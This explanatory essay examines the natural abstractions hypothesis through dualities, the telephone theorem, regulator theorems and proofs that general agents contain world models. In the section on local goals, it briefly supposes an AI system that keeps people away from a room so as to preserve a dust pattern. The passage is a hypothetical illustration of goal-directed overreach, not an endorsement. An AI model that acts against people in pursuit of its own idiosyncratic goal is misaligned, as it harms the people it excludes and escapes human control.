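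A place inside the space doesn't correspond to a place on the boundary. Ahmed Almheiri, Xi Dong and Daniel Harlow pointed out in 2014 that if the boundary is cut into three equal parts, any two of them together determine what happens at the centre of the space, but no single part does. De Haro and Cinti compare this to an error-correcting code, which spreads out a message so that it survives the loss of some symbols.

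Our universe seems to have a different overall curvature, so this duality doesn't describe it directly. The boundary theory is still useful for modelling strange metals, whose electrons interact very strongly. Direct calculation is mostly impractical, so physicists instead study the theory's dual, an electrically charged black hole.

### Are dual theories the same theory?

Philosophers have defended three answers. One is from De Haro and Butterfield (2019), who hold in *On Symmetry and Duality* that dual theories are matching representations of a common core, which is itself a theory. Anything found in only one of the dual theories is then like a choice of coordinates. This fits early quantum mechanics well. Erwin Schrödinger described particles with waves and Werner Heisenberg used matrices, and physicists treated these as rival theories until John von Neumann found the mathematics behind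 both. *On Dualities and Equivalences Between Physical Theories* (2018) gives a more striking example, in which two theories share a common core although one contains bosons and the other fermions, the two basic types of particle.

Another answer is that duals are rivals, so at most one can be true and we can't find out which from any evidence. This follows if we take everything in each theory literally, including the parts without a counterpart in the other. *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (2018) describes Butterfield's argument that duals can match exactly in their mathematics and still make incompatible claims about the world.

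Many physicists regard duals as one theory written in two ways, because every prediction of one translates into a prediction of the other. De Haro and Cinti think a mathematical match is not enough, and also require that matching parts of the two theories refer to the same things. *Theoretical Equivalence and Duality* (2019) calls this stricter relation "physical equivalence". By this test, they conclude that the Ising duals are different theories, because one describes a hot magnet and the other a cold one. Ferrari and colleagues nevertheless describe the two as representations of the same physical theory.

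This disagreement seems to be mostly about how people use the duality. If they use it to compare two real magnets, a thermometer can distinguish them. If they use the dual spins as new variables for one cold magnet, both descriptions are about that magnet, and K* is a number in a formula, not something a thermometer measures.

Some theories that seem to predict the same things make different predictions when they have to cover more of the world. In empty space, Maxwell's equations stay the same if we replace the electric field E with cB and the magnetic field B with −E/c, where c is the speed of light. A learner that had seen only light could therefore call either field "electric". The swap would turn an electron into a particle with magnetic charge, which nobody has observed, so a single electron is enough to tell the two fields apart. For this reason, some philosophers call dual theories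 equivalent only if they describe everything there is.

Whether two minds with dual theories can understand each other depends less on which answer is right than on whether they have the dictionary. But the dictionary doesn't make them equally good at the same tasks, because a problem that is hard in one dual is often easy in the other, as with the strange metals. If the two minds have limited computing power, they could find quite different questions easy.

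### Which variables count as the parts

The 2023 review of Wentworth's programme objects that a natural abstraction depends on the variables used to describe a system. Its example is a pair of particles always on the same side of zero. To put numbers on it, suppose a coin toss places both particles near +5 or both near −5, with independent bell-shaped scatter of about one unit. Either position reveals the toss, and once we know the toss, one position doesn't help predict the other. The toss is therefore a natural latent carrying one bit of information.

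Now describe the same particles by their centre of mass and their separation:

c = (x₁ + x₂) / 2 and d = x₂ − x₁.

The separation depends only on the scatter and is independent of the centre of mass, so there is no shared information for a natural latent to capture. The particles are the same in both descriptions, and physicists routinely use both.

Wentworth replied that the local structure of the universe very strongly favours some variables. It makes no sense to mix the states of several distant patches of space into one variable, and an evolving creature's senses don't provide such mixtures. People can describe the inside of each patch however they like without changing what the patches share. This answers the example if the particles are far apart, because no instrument at one place can read their centre of mass. If both are inside one atom, they belong to the same patch and the choice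 of variables is harmless.

The reviewers were not fully convinced. They thought that the centre of mass of many particles is a reasonable variable, and that many small local changes of variables can add up to a change that links distant places. With the coins, for example, each match depends on two neighbouring coins, but someone who has only the matches and the last coin needs the whole row of matches to work out the first coin.

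Duality makes the problem worse. In a large, cold Ising magnet, any sizeable patch reveals whether the whole magnet points up or down, and distant patches are nearly independent once we know the direction, so the direction is a natural latent. The dual variables behave like a hot magnet, whose distant patches have almost nothing in common, so they have no such latent. They can't represent the direction at all, because reversing every spin doesn't change which neighbours match. *Additivity, Haag duality, and non-invertible symmetries* (2025) calls the Kramers-Wannier map non-invertible, meaning that it can't be completely undone. Variables interact only with their neighbours in both descriptions, so we can't choose between them by preferring local interactions.

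### How often locality leaves a choice

Cotler and colleagues argue that such cases are rare. They consider a quantum system for which we know only the possible energies, not how it divides into parts. For most systems, no division makes the interactions local. If one does, they argue, it is almost always the only one. They proved that if a class of local systems contains a single example without a dual (a second division that also makes the interactions local), almost none of its members have one. They then searched by computer for duals of 1,000 random spin chains and found none. The proof applies to finite systems, and the search covered only short chains. They did find many duals for the Ising chain, which they consider special.

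The physicist Cristi Stoica rejects the general method, arguing in *Does the Hamiltonian determine the tensor product structure and the 3d space?* (2024) that any method of this kind gives infinitely many divisions into parts. For example, shifting the usual division forward by a century according to the laws of motion gives a division in which the laws look exactly the same, but the present state of the world looks like the state a century from now. Cotler and colleagues count the two divisions as equivalent because they are interested only in the form of the laws, but the divisions are very different for an observer who wants to know what is happening now. Stoica's *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"* (2026) adds that choosing a division by hand and then saying that it emerged is like fixing the masses of particles by hand and saying that they emerged.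 Others remain optimistic, and *Causality from the spectrum* (2026) tries to recover the order of causes and effects in a similar way, under certain constraints.

Real observers know more than a system's list of energies, because they are part of the system or have instruments that interact with it. Cotler and colleagues suggest that an observer can last only in a description with local interactions, since in any other it would quickly spread out and lose its identity. Instruments can also give an observer a reason to choose between two local descriptions. Suppose a weak magnetic field acts on each spin of the Ising chain separately, in the direction in which neighbours align. In the dual description, the field's term for a single spin involves every variable from that point to the end of the chain. Anyone who can apply such a field has a good reason to treat the spins as the parts. An observer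 who could detect only whether neighbours match would have no reason to prefer either description.

Wentworth's reply therefore works well for systems that are part of a larger world, such as magnets and gases. But it depends on how the observer interacts with the system as well as on the system's own laws. It gives no way to choose between two dual theories of everything, because there is nothing outside the system they describe that could favor one of them.

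### What the translation theorem covers

In Wentworth and Lorell's theorem of 2025, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They must also agree on what those parts are, and each must have a latent that makes the parts independent, Λ_A for Alice and Λ_B for Bob. Their latents can otherwise be as different as they like. The theorem says that

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) = 0 for every Λ_B that Bob could have

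if and only if Λ_A is a natural latent, which means that either part alone is also enough to determine it.

To prove this, suppose Alice's latent is natural. Each part alone determines it, so the parts share the information it contains. Bob's latent accounts for everything they share, so it must contain this information. Conversely, Bob could use the full state of either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since either one makes the two parts independent. If Alice's latent is a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone, so it is natural.

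The result still holds approximately when there are small errors. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of a thousand. From the second batch, we can tell with near certainty whether heads were in the majority in the first, with 0.058 bits of uncertainty left on average. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows only the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first batch.

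The theorem handles gauge freedom correctly. Suppose a uniform magnetic field fills a laboratory, and X₁ and X₂ are readings from instruments at opposite ends. The strength of the field is a natural latent, so Bob can calculate it whatever potential he uses. If Alice always follows the same convention for A, her potential contains the same information as the field. If she picks a gauge at random each time, her choice can't be inferred from either set of readings, and the theorem doesn't imply that Bob can work it out.

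The theorem also covers part of the difference between the two forms of mechanics. A double pendulum that swings hard enough is chaotic, so if there is no friction, rough measurements from one minute and from another an hour later have little in common except the energy. Any learner that predicts both minutes correctly and has a latent that explains the connection between them must be able to calculate the energy, whichever equations it uses. The theorem doesn't imply that the equations can be translated into each other.

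The theorem applies to dualities only if Alice and Bob observe the same parts, X₁ and X₂. If both see patches of spins in a cold magnet, Bob can do all his calculations with dual variables. His latent must still reveal whether the magnet points up or down, as long as it accounts for what the patches share and he predicts the patches as well as Alice does. If Bob sees only whether neighbouring spins match, he observes different parts from Alice, and the theorem doesn't apply.

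Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate should look for parts of the world that have natural latents and use words for those. People and machines can usually do this because they can point at the same patch of a magnet or the same end of a laboratory. An observer inside anti-de Sitter space and one on its boundary would first have to find something they could both point at.

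## The reply that only certain information reaches far away

Two minds that can point at the same distant parts of the world can translate some of their concepts, but only if they want a summary of what those parts share. Wentworth thinks nearly every agent will want such a summary, because most things an agent cares about are far from it in space or time, and very little information travels that far. Agents with different goals would then need the same few facts.

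*Abstraction = Information at a Distance* illustrates this with a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles. To plan the route within Los Angeles, a driver needs to know which highway the car will arrive on and roughly when, but not which streets it took out of San Francisco. In general, a summary f(X) of the nearby variables X is enough for predicting everything far away if it is a sufficient statistic for those distant variables.

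Planning also requires that any two ways of acting on X that give the same f(X) have the same effects far away. The driver can then decide to reach the highway by noon and work out the streets later.

In another of his examples, an astronomer predicts the Sun's path while treating every other star as a point. A star's exact shape changes its gravitational pull by a fraction of at most roughly (radius / distance)². For a star the size of the Sun at the distance of our nearest neighbour, this is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. Anyone who cares about the motion of other stars, for whatever reason, therefore needs only the star's mass and position.

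*Natural Abstractions* gives the example of a mouse that runs from a cat. The mouse needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving. The movement of each hair also affects the air around the cat, but noise swamps the effect before it reaches the mouse in a usable form. The cat's owner, who wants it indoors by evening, needs the same two facts.

### Blankets and the telephone theorem

Wentworth made the argument more exact in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), named after the party game of whispering a message down a line. Physical influences pass only between neighbouring places, so a toaster can affect a thermometer across the kitchen only through what lies between them. If we knew everything that crossed a closed shell around the toaster, looking inside the shell would tell us nothing more about the outside. A set of variables that separates two parts of the world in this way is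 a Markov blanket. For example, the walls of a closed box, together with its contents at the moments when someone closes and opens it, form a Markov blanket.

Now draw larger and larger shells around the first. Call the toaster M₀ and the shells M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Whatever a shell reveals about the toaster must have come through the shell before it, so the shells behave like the players in the game. The theorem follows in four steps:

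1. No layer can contain more information about M₀ than the layer before it, so I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) ≤ I(M₀; Mₙ).
2. Mutual information can't fall below zero, and a quantity that only falls but has a floor must level off.
3. Once it has nearly levelled off, each layer passes on almost everything it has about M₀.
4. If a layer passes on everything, an ideal reasoner who sees Mₙ and one who sees Mₙ₊₁ must have the same beliefs about M₀.

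The last step gives an equation. Let fₙ(Mₙ) be the probabilities that an ideal reasoner assigns to M₀ after seeing Mₙ. Then

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁).

Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint, meaning that some quantity has the same value whichever layer we compute it from. In the party game, for example, the length of the original message survives a long line of players only if they nearly always whisper something as long as what they heard.

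Suppose players pass along a message of two random bits, and each player copies the first bit correctly but flips the second with probability 0.1. The first bit stays correct after any number of steps. Each step shrinks the second bit's advantage over a coin toss by a fifth, so after n steps it is correct with probability (1 + 0.8ⁿ) / 2, which approaches 1/2 as n grows.

| Steps | Chance that the second bit is right | Information left about the second bit | Information left about the whole message |
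|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 | 1.53 |
| 5 | 66% | 0.079 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 55% | 0.0083 | 1.01 |
| 20 | 50.6% | 0.0001 | 1.0001 |

An agent twenty steps away might care only about the second bit, but almost no information about that bit reaches it. Any summary it keeps of the message will be the first bit, as it would be for everyone else at that distance. More careful players would only delay this. With an error rate of 0.01, the second bit would be just as useless after about 221 steps.

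### From transmission to redundancy

Information that gets through many layers must be present in each of them, so if one layer were erased, the information could be recovered from the others. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* bases a definition on this idea. It considers a system with many parts and a procedure that discards the state of one part, then draws a new state at random according to how likely each state is given the other parts. The procedure is repeated many times on different parts. The redundant information is whatever can still be learned about the original state from the final one.

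Suppose the system is a coin and a written record of how it landed. If the record is always right, we can redraw each from the other any number of times without losing the result. If the record is wrong a tenth of the time, each redraw has a 0.1 chance of changing the result, so the original fades exactly as the second bit of the message does. In the turning gear, redrawing one patch of metal changes its jostling but keeps its average rotation, because the other patches fix the speed.

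Wentworth argues that anything that travels far along any sequence of blankets is redundant in this sense, so one summary works for all sequences. The idea is convincing, but the proof is only a sketch, and the review *Natural Abstractions* expresses uncertainty about whether it can be completed.

Many copies together can also preserve information that no single copy does. In one of Wentworth's examples, someone cuts two pieces of string to match a first piece, throws the first away, cuts two more to match each of those, and so on. Suppose each cut is typically off by 1 mm. After 20 rounds there are about a million strings, and any one of them is typically off by about 4.5 mm. But their average is typically off by only about 1 mm, because the later errors each affect few strings and mostly cancel out. The average length typically changes by only about a thousandth of a millimetre between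 the last two rounds.

These averages are never exactly equal, so the theorem's constraint fails at every finite step, although it gets ever closer to holding. *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions* stresses this because short summaries of the theorem make it sound as if only exactly conserved quantities could carry information far away. Wentworth suspects that every quantity conserved only in the limit is an average of this kind. That would fit familiar abstractions such as the gear's speed.

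### Goals about things close at hand

The theorem excludes only information that noise has already removed. In Harwood's pixel game, a pixel keeps its colour until a player flips it, so all 36 bits of the board reach every later step intact. The theorem holds there, but it gives neither player a reason to adopt the other's categories. Similarly, distance doesn't explain why a dentist should use the same concepts for the surface of a patient's tooth as someone who will never see it.

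"Far away" here means separated by many steps that lose information, rather than by a large physical distance. Starlight crosses trillions of kilometres of nearly empty space and still shows what the star is made of. Two people in a noisy room can be farther apart in this sense than two stars.

Wentworth gives two answers to the objection that some goals are local. The first is that many of these goals are distant in time. A bacterium swims towards food that touches its surface, but this helps it survive, and many noisy steps separate the present bacterium from the future one. Similarly, an agent that learns to collect rewards receives them after it acts. The second answer is that an agent that cares only about its immediate surroundings, and needs nothing from further away even as a means, will stay where it is and hardly affect anyone.

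The first answer covers a great many goals. The second mostly limits the hypothesis to agents that matter to others, and some of those agents have local goals. Suppose an AI system's goal is to preserve the exact pattern of dust in one room. To keep people out, it would need ordinary concepts such as doors, people and money, so we would understand much of its behaviour. But its concept of the right pattern would be peculiar to it. Distance explains why agents share concepts for the means they use, but in this case it doesn't explain the agent's concept of its goal.

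### Recording a detail makes it last

Agents can also protect a detail that would otherwise fade. Suppose the players pass on several copies of the second bit, each of which flips independently with probability 0.1, and at every step someone resets all the copies to the majority value. After 20 steps, the information left is:

| Copies | Information left about the second bit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 bits |
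| 3 | 0.073 |
| 11 | 0.95 |

With eleven copies, nearly everyone could use a detail that nobody could use before. A commenter on Wentworth's post similarly noted that someone who misheard a remark in conversation can ask about it a week later. This is consistent with the theorem because the speaker's memory is part of every layer in between, but it means that what survives depends partly on what people decide to remember.

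Which information reaches far away can depend on skill as well as memory. A commenter on *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* gave the example of row hammer, a weakness of computer memory. Programmers ignore the electric charge in individual memory cells, which is normally safe. But reading one row of cells very many times can disturb the charge in the next row and flip the bits stored there. Attackers have used such flips to take control of computers, so charge that usually affects nothing more than a few millionths of a metre away can have effects across a network.

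Wentworth accepts that an artificial category can become natural if influential agents use it, because it then helps predict things in many distant places. For example, a few people settled on the English keyboard layout in the 1870s for reasons that hardly matter now, but anyone can read it off hundreds of millions of keyboards, and it helps predict typing errors. This can happen without agents too. One tree's genetic sequence tells us a lot about billions of similar trees, but if the Earth were destroyed and only that tree remained, most of its sequence would predict nothing elsewhere.

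This reply works well for widely copied categories, and it explains why money and chess can be natural abstractions although people invented them. But it doesn't cover private records. The date of a first meeting may survive in a diary for fifty years and matter a great deal to the diary's owner, while nobody else has a use for it.

### Large effects that nobody can predict

Small details can have large consequences, as when a tiny difference in where a lottery ball starts decides who becomes a millionaire. Wentworth's summaries leave such details out because the summaries concern what an agent can predict. This seems right for planning, since an agent that can't measure the ball's position finely enough has no reason to prefer one starting position to another, however much it cares who wins.

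But which effects are predictable depends on the agent. In 1961, the mathematicians Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon took a small hidden computer to Las Vegas, timed the ball and wheel in roulette, and estimated where the ball would land. Other players reasonably treated the ball's speed as useless, although it had always affected where the ball landed, and a stopwatch and some physics were enough to use it. Chaos limits prediction much more strictly in a gas, but many ordinary systems are more like roulette.

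The theorem also does not account for limits on computation, so the information that survives could be encrypted and useless to any real observer. Wentworth lists deterministic computation among the loopholes in his argument.

### Which route, and how far

Which information gets through also depends on the route. If we move outwards from the hub of the turning gear through rings of metal, we can still learn the speed from the outer rings, but not the hub's mass. If we instead follow the whole gear over time and someone switches off the motor, friction destroys the information about the speed within seconds, while the mass stays the same for decades. An observer who reasons across space would therefore keep different facts about the gear than one who reasons across time.

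Wentworth introduced resampling partly to remove this dependence, but using it requires choosing how many copies of a value are enough. The reviewers point out that if a system contains every value exactly twice, all its information is redundant, including details that no third part shares.

The amount of drift also depends on the number of redraws. Suppose 100 people measure a stick, each with a typical error of 1 mm, and we alternately redraw the length from the measurements and the measurements from the length. Each redraw moves the estimate by about 0.1 mm, so it drifts about 1 mm after 100 redraws and about 10 mm after 10,000. With a million measurements, it would drift only about 0.01 mm after 100 redraws. Wentworth's cleanest results are for systems with infinitely many parts, where some information never drifts. In a finite system, he expects nearly everything to drift away eventually,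 though this can take a very long time.

The theorem also describes the limit of infinite distance, where the gear's speed counts as a detail. The reviewers note that the speed matters to someone a few feet away, but noise would destroy information about it long before that information reached another galaxy, and the speed won't matter at all at the end of the universe.

If a third bit in the message flips with probability 0.0001 per step, the information in the whole message falls from 3 bits to 1.98 after 20 steps, is still 1.92 after 100, and drops to 1.01 after 10,000. Observers between 20 and 100 steps away would all keep the first and third bits, but the theorem guarantees only the first. The reviewers suggest looking for such plateaus, where information stays nearly constant over a long stretch, and a commenter proposed asking how far each piece of information travels instead of whether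 it travels forever. This would suit everyday concepts better, though it brings back the question of which distances an observer cares about.

Wentworth agrees that abstractions belong to finite distances and has worked on versions of the theorem for them. One version drops the chain of blankets. It starts with a target Y and many parts that carry information about it. The parts are removed one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information about Y. The total loss can't exceed H(Y). With 1,000 parts and a target of 10 bits, some removal must therefore lose 0.01 bits or less, and at that point removing any one remaining part would lose almost nothing. The hope is that interesting abstractions lie at such plateaus. But the argument doesn't rule out a plateau that comes only after all the information about Y is gone.

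Another version, from 2023, limits how far resampling can spread changes. If each round affects only neighbouring parts, then after T rounds, regions more than 2T steps apart are independent given the starting state, because no random draw could have affected both. This result holds at finite distances, but the starting state is as detailed as the system itself, so showing that only a small part of it matters takes a further argument.

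### How much survives, and in what pieces

The theorem also holds for a chain that loses no information, so it doesn't imply that the surviving information is small. A gut bacterium's genome, for example, contains about nine million bits, and the cell copies it so accurately that only about one division in a thousand introduces a mutation. Nearly all of this information passes from one generation to the next, but writing it out would take a book several times as long as a novel.

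In 2022 Wentworth thought he had basically proved that the information relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. He later agreed that this was too strong and that he had relied on intuitions from physics. In slides for a talk, he treats the small size of such summaries as an empirical finding and adds that something like it must hold fairly often for science to work. Examples like the sled support the claim, and this is a better basis for it.

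The theorem also does not divide the information into concepts. If two random bits both survive perfectly, an agent that can store only one bit might keep the first, the second or whether they match, and the theorem does not favor any of these choices. So even when distance limits all agents to the same information, their goals can still determine how they group it.

A commenter on *The Telephone Theorem* noticed a related gap. The theorem follows one source of information along one chain, but agents may care about many different distant things. Suppose a sorting office sends one letter to each of 1,000 towns, and every letter arrives intact. Two agents who care about different towns need different letters, even though both goals are distant and noise has destroyed nothing that either agent needs.

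The reply is therefore strongest for goals that depend on the same few lasting quantities, such as goals about next year's harvest, the route of a ship, or the temperature of a town in winter. People who want opposite things from a harvest still have to track rainfall, soil and the number of people to feed. The reply doesn't cover goals about nearby details or details that only one agent has preserved, and it is weak for agents whose distant goals depend on separate pieces of information. An agent that doesn't yet know which town will matter to it has a reason to learn something about all the letters, but that reason comes from uncertainty about its goals, not from distance.

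## The reply that general agents need the same abstractions

An agent that doesn't yet know its goals has a reason to learn more than any one goal requires. Wentworth relied on this point when Soto questioned him about goals in 2024. Wentworth hopes to find the concepts inside an AI system and use them to point the system at a target people choose. Soto asked why he wasn't worried that the system might already have a goal about some pattern of molecules, and that its concepts might have changed to follow that pattern.

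Wentworth replied that some goals reward general intelligence. His example is a board game whose players learn only late in the game how to win. Until then, they can collect resources, gather information and build tools that would help under most rules. An agent playing such a game should learn many abstractions in advance and be able to pick up others once its immediate goals become clear. Wentworth thinks people are like this, and he expects the same of any AI system capable enough to be dangerous or very useful. A person and such a system might track different things at a given moment, but each could learn the other's concepts when needed. He also expects the system to already know the most widely relevant abstractions, including general facts about people.

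Wentworth has a theorem about how much information a general agent must keep. It is harder to show that different agents would organise this information into the same concepts.

### Why memory must hold a full model

The theorem repairs an older one. A regulator controls a system, as a thermostat controls a room. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that, among the most successful regulators, the simplest must have the same structure as the system. Wentworth objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that they proved only that such a regulator's output is a fixed function of the system's state. Even a regulator that always does the same thing meets this condition. Harwood adds in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* that the result describes only a regulator's behavior, not what is inside it.

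Wentworth's stronger version, the "gooder regulator" theorem, adds memory and a delay:

- S is the state of the system, which the agent may not see directly.
- X is what the agent observes early on.
- M is what it stores in memory, worked out from X.
- Y is later information that determines the task.
- R is the agent's action, which it chooses from M and Y alone.

Suppose an agent looks at the evening sky (X), estimates the probability p that it will rain tomorrow (S), writes a note (M) and forgets the sky. In the morning, it learns the price (Y) of a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. It should buy the ticket if p is higher than the price. What the note must contain depends on which prices are possible:

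| Possible prices | What the note must record | Number of different notes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | Whether p is above 30% | 2 |
| 10, 20, 30 … 90 cents | Which of ten ranges p is in | 10 |
| Any price | p itself | Unlimited |

For any two different values of p in the last row, there is a price between them at which the agent should buy under one value and refuse under the other. This makes the set of tasks rich enough in Wentworth's sense. The posterior, P(S | X), consists of the probabilities an ideal reasoner assigns to S after seeing X. A set of tasks is rich enough if, for every two posteriors the agent might end up with, at least one possible task has a different best action under one than under the other.

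The proof is short if we assume that there is only one best strategy, meaning one best action for each possible task:

1. If two observations lead to the same posterior, the agent faces the same problem in every task, so the same strategy is best.
2. If they lead to different posteriors, the best action differs for at least one task, so the best strategies differ.
3. The agent acts on M and Y alone, so M must determine the strategy, and therefore the posterior.
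4. A memory that stores as little as possible won't distinguish two observations that lead to the same posterior.

M and the posterior therefore determine each other. This result doesn't depend on the agent's particular goals, as long as its set of tasks is rich enough. But the theorem assumes that the agent makes the best possible decisions and that storage is scarce enough for it to keep nothing unnecessary. The theorem also doesn't restrict the format of the memory, so the memory could be an encrypted copy of the posterior.

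### Keeping everything is not summarising

The theorem can require an agent to remember far more than an abstraction would hold. Suppose an agent sees a 6-by-6 board of black and white pixels once and later has to name the colour of one pixel, without knowing in advance which. Any two different boards differ in at least one pixel, so these 36 tasks are rich enough to force the agent to store all 36 bits. Every such agent would store the same information, a complete copy of the board, but the agents might have no concepts in common.

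The posterior is small only if S is limited to things about which the observations reveal little, such as the later state of a box of gas. In that case, the arguments from distance and from late goals support each other, because noise limits what an agent could use and late goals give it a reason to keep all the information it could use. In the sorting office, by contrast, an agent with late goals would have to remember all 1,000 letters.

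An agent without enough memory for the whole posterior has to choose what to leave out, and that choice again depends on its goals. Suppose p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, the ticket costs either 20 or 80 cents, and the agent can store only one bit. If the 20-cent price is more common, it should store whether p is above 20%. If the 80-cent price is more common, it should store whether p is above 80%. Two agents with the same evidence and the same list of possible tasks will therefore keep different summaries if one expects mostly 20-cent tickets and the other mostly 80-cent tickets.

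### Reading a model from an agent's choices

Real agents make mistakes, so a theorem about perfect decisions may not apply to them. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem that allows for mistakes. The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can see. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as eventually reaching the kitchen and then immediately turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent's failure rate is at most δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

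Let P be the true probability that a given action in one state leads to another. From the agent's choices alone, one can calculate an estimate P̂ whose error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.3, the guarantee is:

| Depth n | Agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best | At least 10% as often |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
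| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

So even an agent that usually fails must contain an accurate model if its success rate on very long goals is at least a modest fraction of the best possible agent's.

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a robot is pushing a stiff door that opens 30% of the time. It presses a red or a blue button, then pushes the door ten times. Red wins if the door opens at most r times, and blue wins if it opens more than r times. When r is 2, blue has a 62% chance of winning, so a perfect robot presses blue. When r is 3, red has a 65% chance, so it presses red. Someone who sees the robot switch from blue to red at r = 3 can infer that the door opens between about 26% and 36% of the time, without seeing the door or looking inside the robot. With a hundred pushes, the range would be about one percentage point wide.

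Short-sighted agents don't need such a model. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent cares only about the result of its next action, its choices need not put any limits on the probabilities. A robot that wants the door open now needs to know only that pushing works better than pulling, and it would behave the same if pushing worked 90% of the time. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) compares this to the weakness in Conant and Ashby's theorem, since a constant response can suffice for immediate control but fails once a task has several steps.

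In the experiment by Richens and colleagues, agents learned from random movement in an environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model's average error still fell at roughly the rate the theorem predicts as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* proves a version of the theorem that requires competence only on average.

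### How much of the world the model covers

Other work has narrowed what an agent has to know. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that an imperfect agent that reacts only to the current state will fail almost completely at some sufficiently long goal. Its behaviour guarantees an accurate model only of the transitions it has mastered, and a wrong model of the others can explain its behaviour equally well. In a maze with 625 cells, their agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both lay on transitions it had mastered, but it often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper on other transitions. Two imperfect general agents could therefore understand different parts of the same world.

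Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, tested agents with and without memory in a corridor that led to a fork, where they had to take the upper or lower arm. In one version of the world, the up and down controls were swapped, and the agents had to discover this. An agent without memory succeeded 19% of the time, and agents with memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time. When agents with memory first reached the fork, their memories contained no sign of which version they were in. After they had tried one arm and come back, a simple classifier could identify the version from their memories with at least 97% accuracy. Under the accompanying theorem, an agent must remember a difference between two worlds only if the difference calls for incompatible actions. If the agent has few goals, most differences don't call for incompatible actions.

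The abstractions an agent needs also depend on its sensors. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem of Richens and colleagues to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. The extension works because the goals concern the real states of the world, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. If the goals concerned only the agent's observations, an agent that saw every state as the same could behave perfectly while knowing nothing about the world behind its observations. Late goals therefore give an agent no reason to model a hidden variable that affects neither its goals nor its observations.

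The variety of goals can also be disputed. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calls the theorem's goals unnatural and instead considers reward-maximising agents, whose behaviour contains only part of the information about the environment. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) similarly derives only a partial model from competence on a fixed set of tasks. Roboticists who build such models still define a good one by its purpose. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a drawer will open, which can ignore the drawer's texture but must allow for a latch.

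All these theorems take the list of states as given, so they don't settle which abstractions an agent will use. Harwood's pixel game has about 2.5 trillion states, counting the cursor's position. No agent would store a separate probability for every move between them, so an agent needs a compact description. The theorems don't favour one description over another. Eisenstat's theory of condensation does favour some, but only for agents that start with the same list of questions.

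However, an agent with an accurate model can work out a concept it has never needed. If someone tells it the rim-and-inner scoring rule, it can calculate which squares to turn white. This is good support for Wentworth's claim that general agents can learn one another's abstractions, but weaker support for the claim that they already use the same ones.

### Harwood's four conditions

Harwood doubts that much of the hypothesis is left once its defenders have dealt with his examples. To avoid them, he thinks, they would have to say that minds form the same abstractions provided that they have

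- similar sensors,
- similar environments,
- similar physical constraints and selection pressures, and
- similar goals.

He finds this dangerously close to what he calls the Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis, the claim that systems share abstractions if they are identical in every respect. He also offers to take any abstraction someone names and design a system that lacks it by changing one of the four conditions.

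He would win this challenge too easily, because a thermostat lacks nearly every concept we could name. A more informative test is whether an agent that loses a concept can still achieve a wide range of goals that it learns about late. One commenter proposed the counting numbers as an abstraction that would survive, along with "bigger", "empty" and "underwater". Numbers are a good candidate, since an agent that can't count will struggle to share out food or plan a long journey. But the Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers, and in experiments they had trouble remembering exact quantities. They are general agents by any reasonable standard, so a capable mind can do without even counting until its goals require it.

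The late-goal argument does remove some of Harwood's conditions. Agents with different final goals can have similar needs if neither knows exactly what it will have to do next. Another commenter suggested that a few factors control long-term conditions in a shared world, so agents with long-term goals will want to understand the same factors. Soto thought that general agents would also overcome the limits of their sensors, as people did with infrared. Some deaf-blind people have learned to understand speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face, a method called Tadoma. Their success shows that a concept can survive the loss of two major senses, though they have human brains and human teachers like everyone else.

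This leaves the environment and the physical constraints. The hypothesis was always about minds that study the same world, so assuming a shared environment doesn't weaken it. The physical constraints restrict it more seriously, because an agent that can't store or compute enough won't be general in the required sense. The hypothesis is then far from trivial, but it covers only capable agents with varied goals and a common world.

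Harwood himself suggested strengthening this reply by proving that an agent can succeed only if it uses a certain set of abstractions. Wentworth calls results about what evolution or training will produce "selection theorems". The gooder regulator theorem is one example, but nobody has yet proved the theorem Harwood suggested.

### Learning what the bees mean

Harwood uses honeybees to distinguish being able to learn a concept from using it by default. Bees perform their waggle dance for flowers more than about 40 metres away. Harwood expects defenders to say that a person can grasp the bees' concept from a short description, and that this is evidence that very different minds can share concepts. He answers that he would acquire the concept only if he cared about understanding bees.

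Even people who did care were slow to learn it. In the 1920s, the biologist Karl von Frisch concluded that bees use one dance for nectar and another for pollen. He took about twenty years to work out that the dances differ according to how far away the food is. Even that is only roughly right, because bees judge how far they have flown largely by how much scenery moves past their eyes. Bees that fly a few metres through a narrow patterned tunnel dance as if they had flown well over a hundred.

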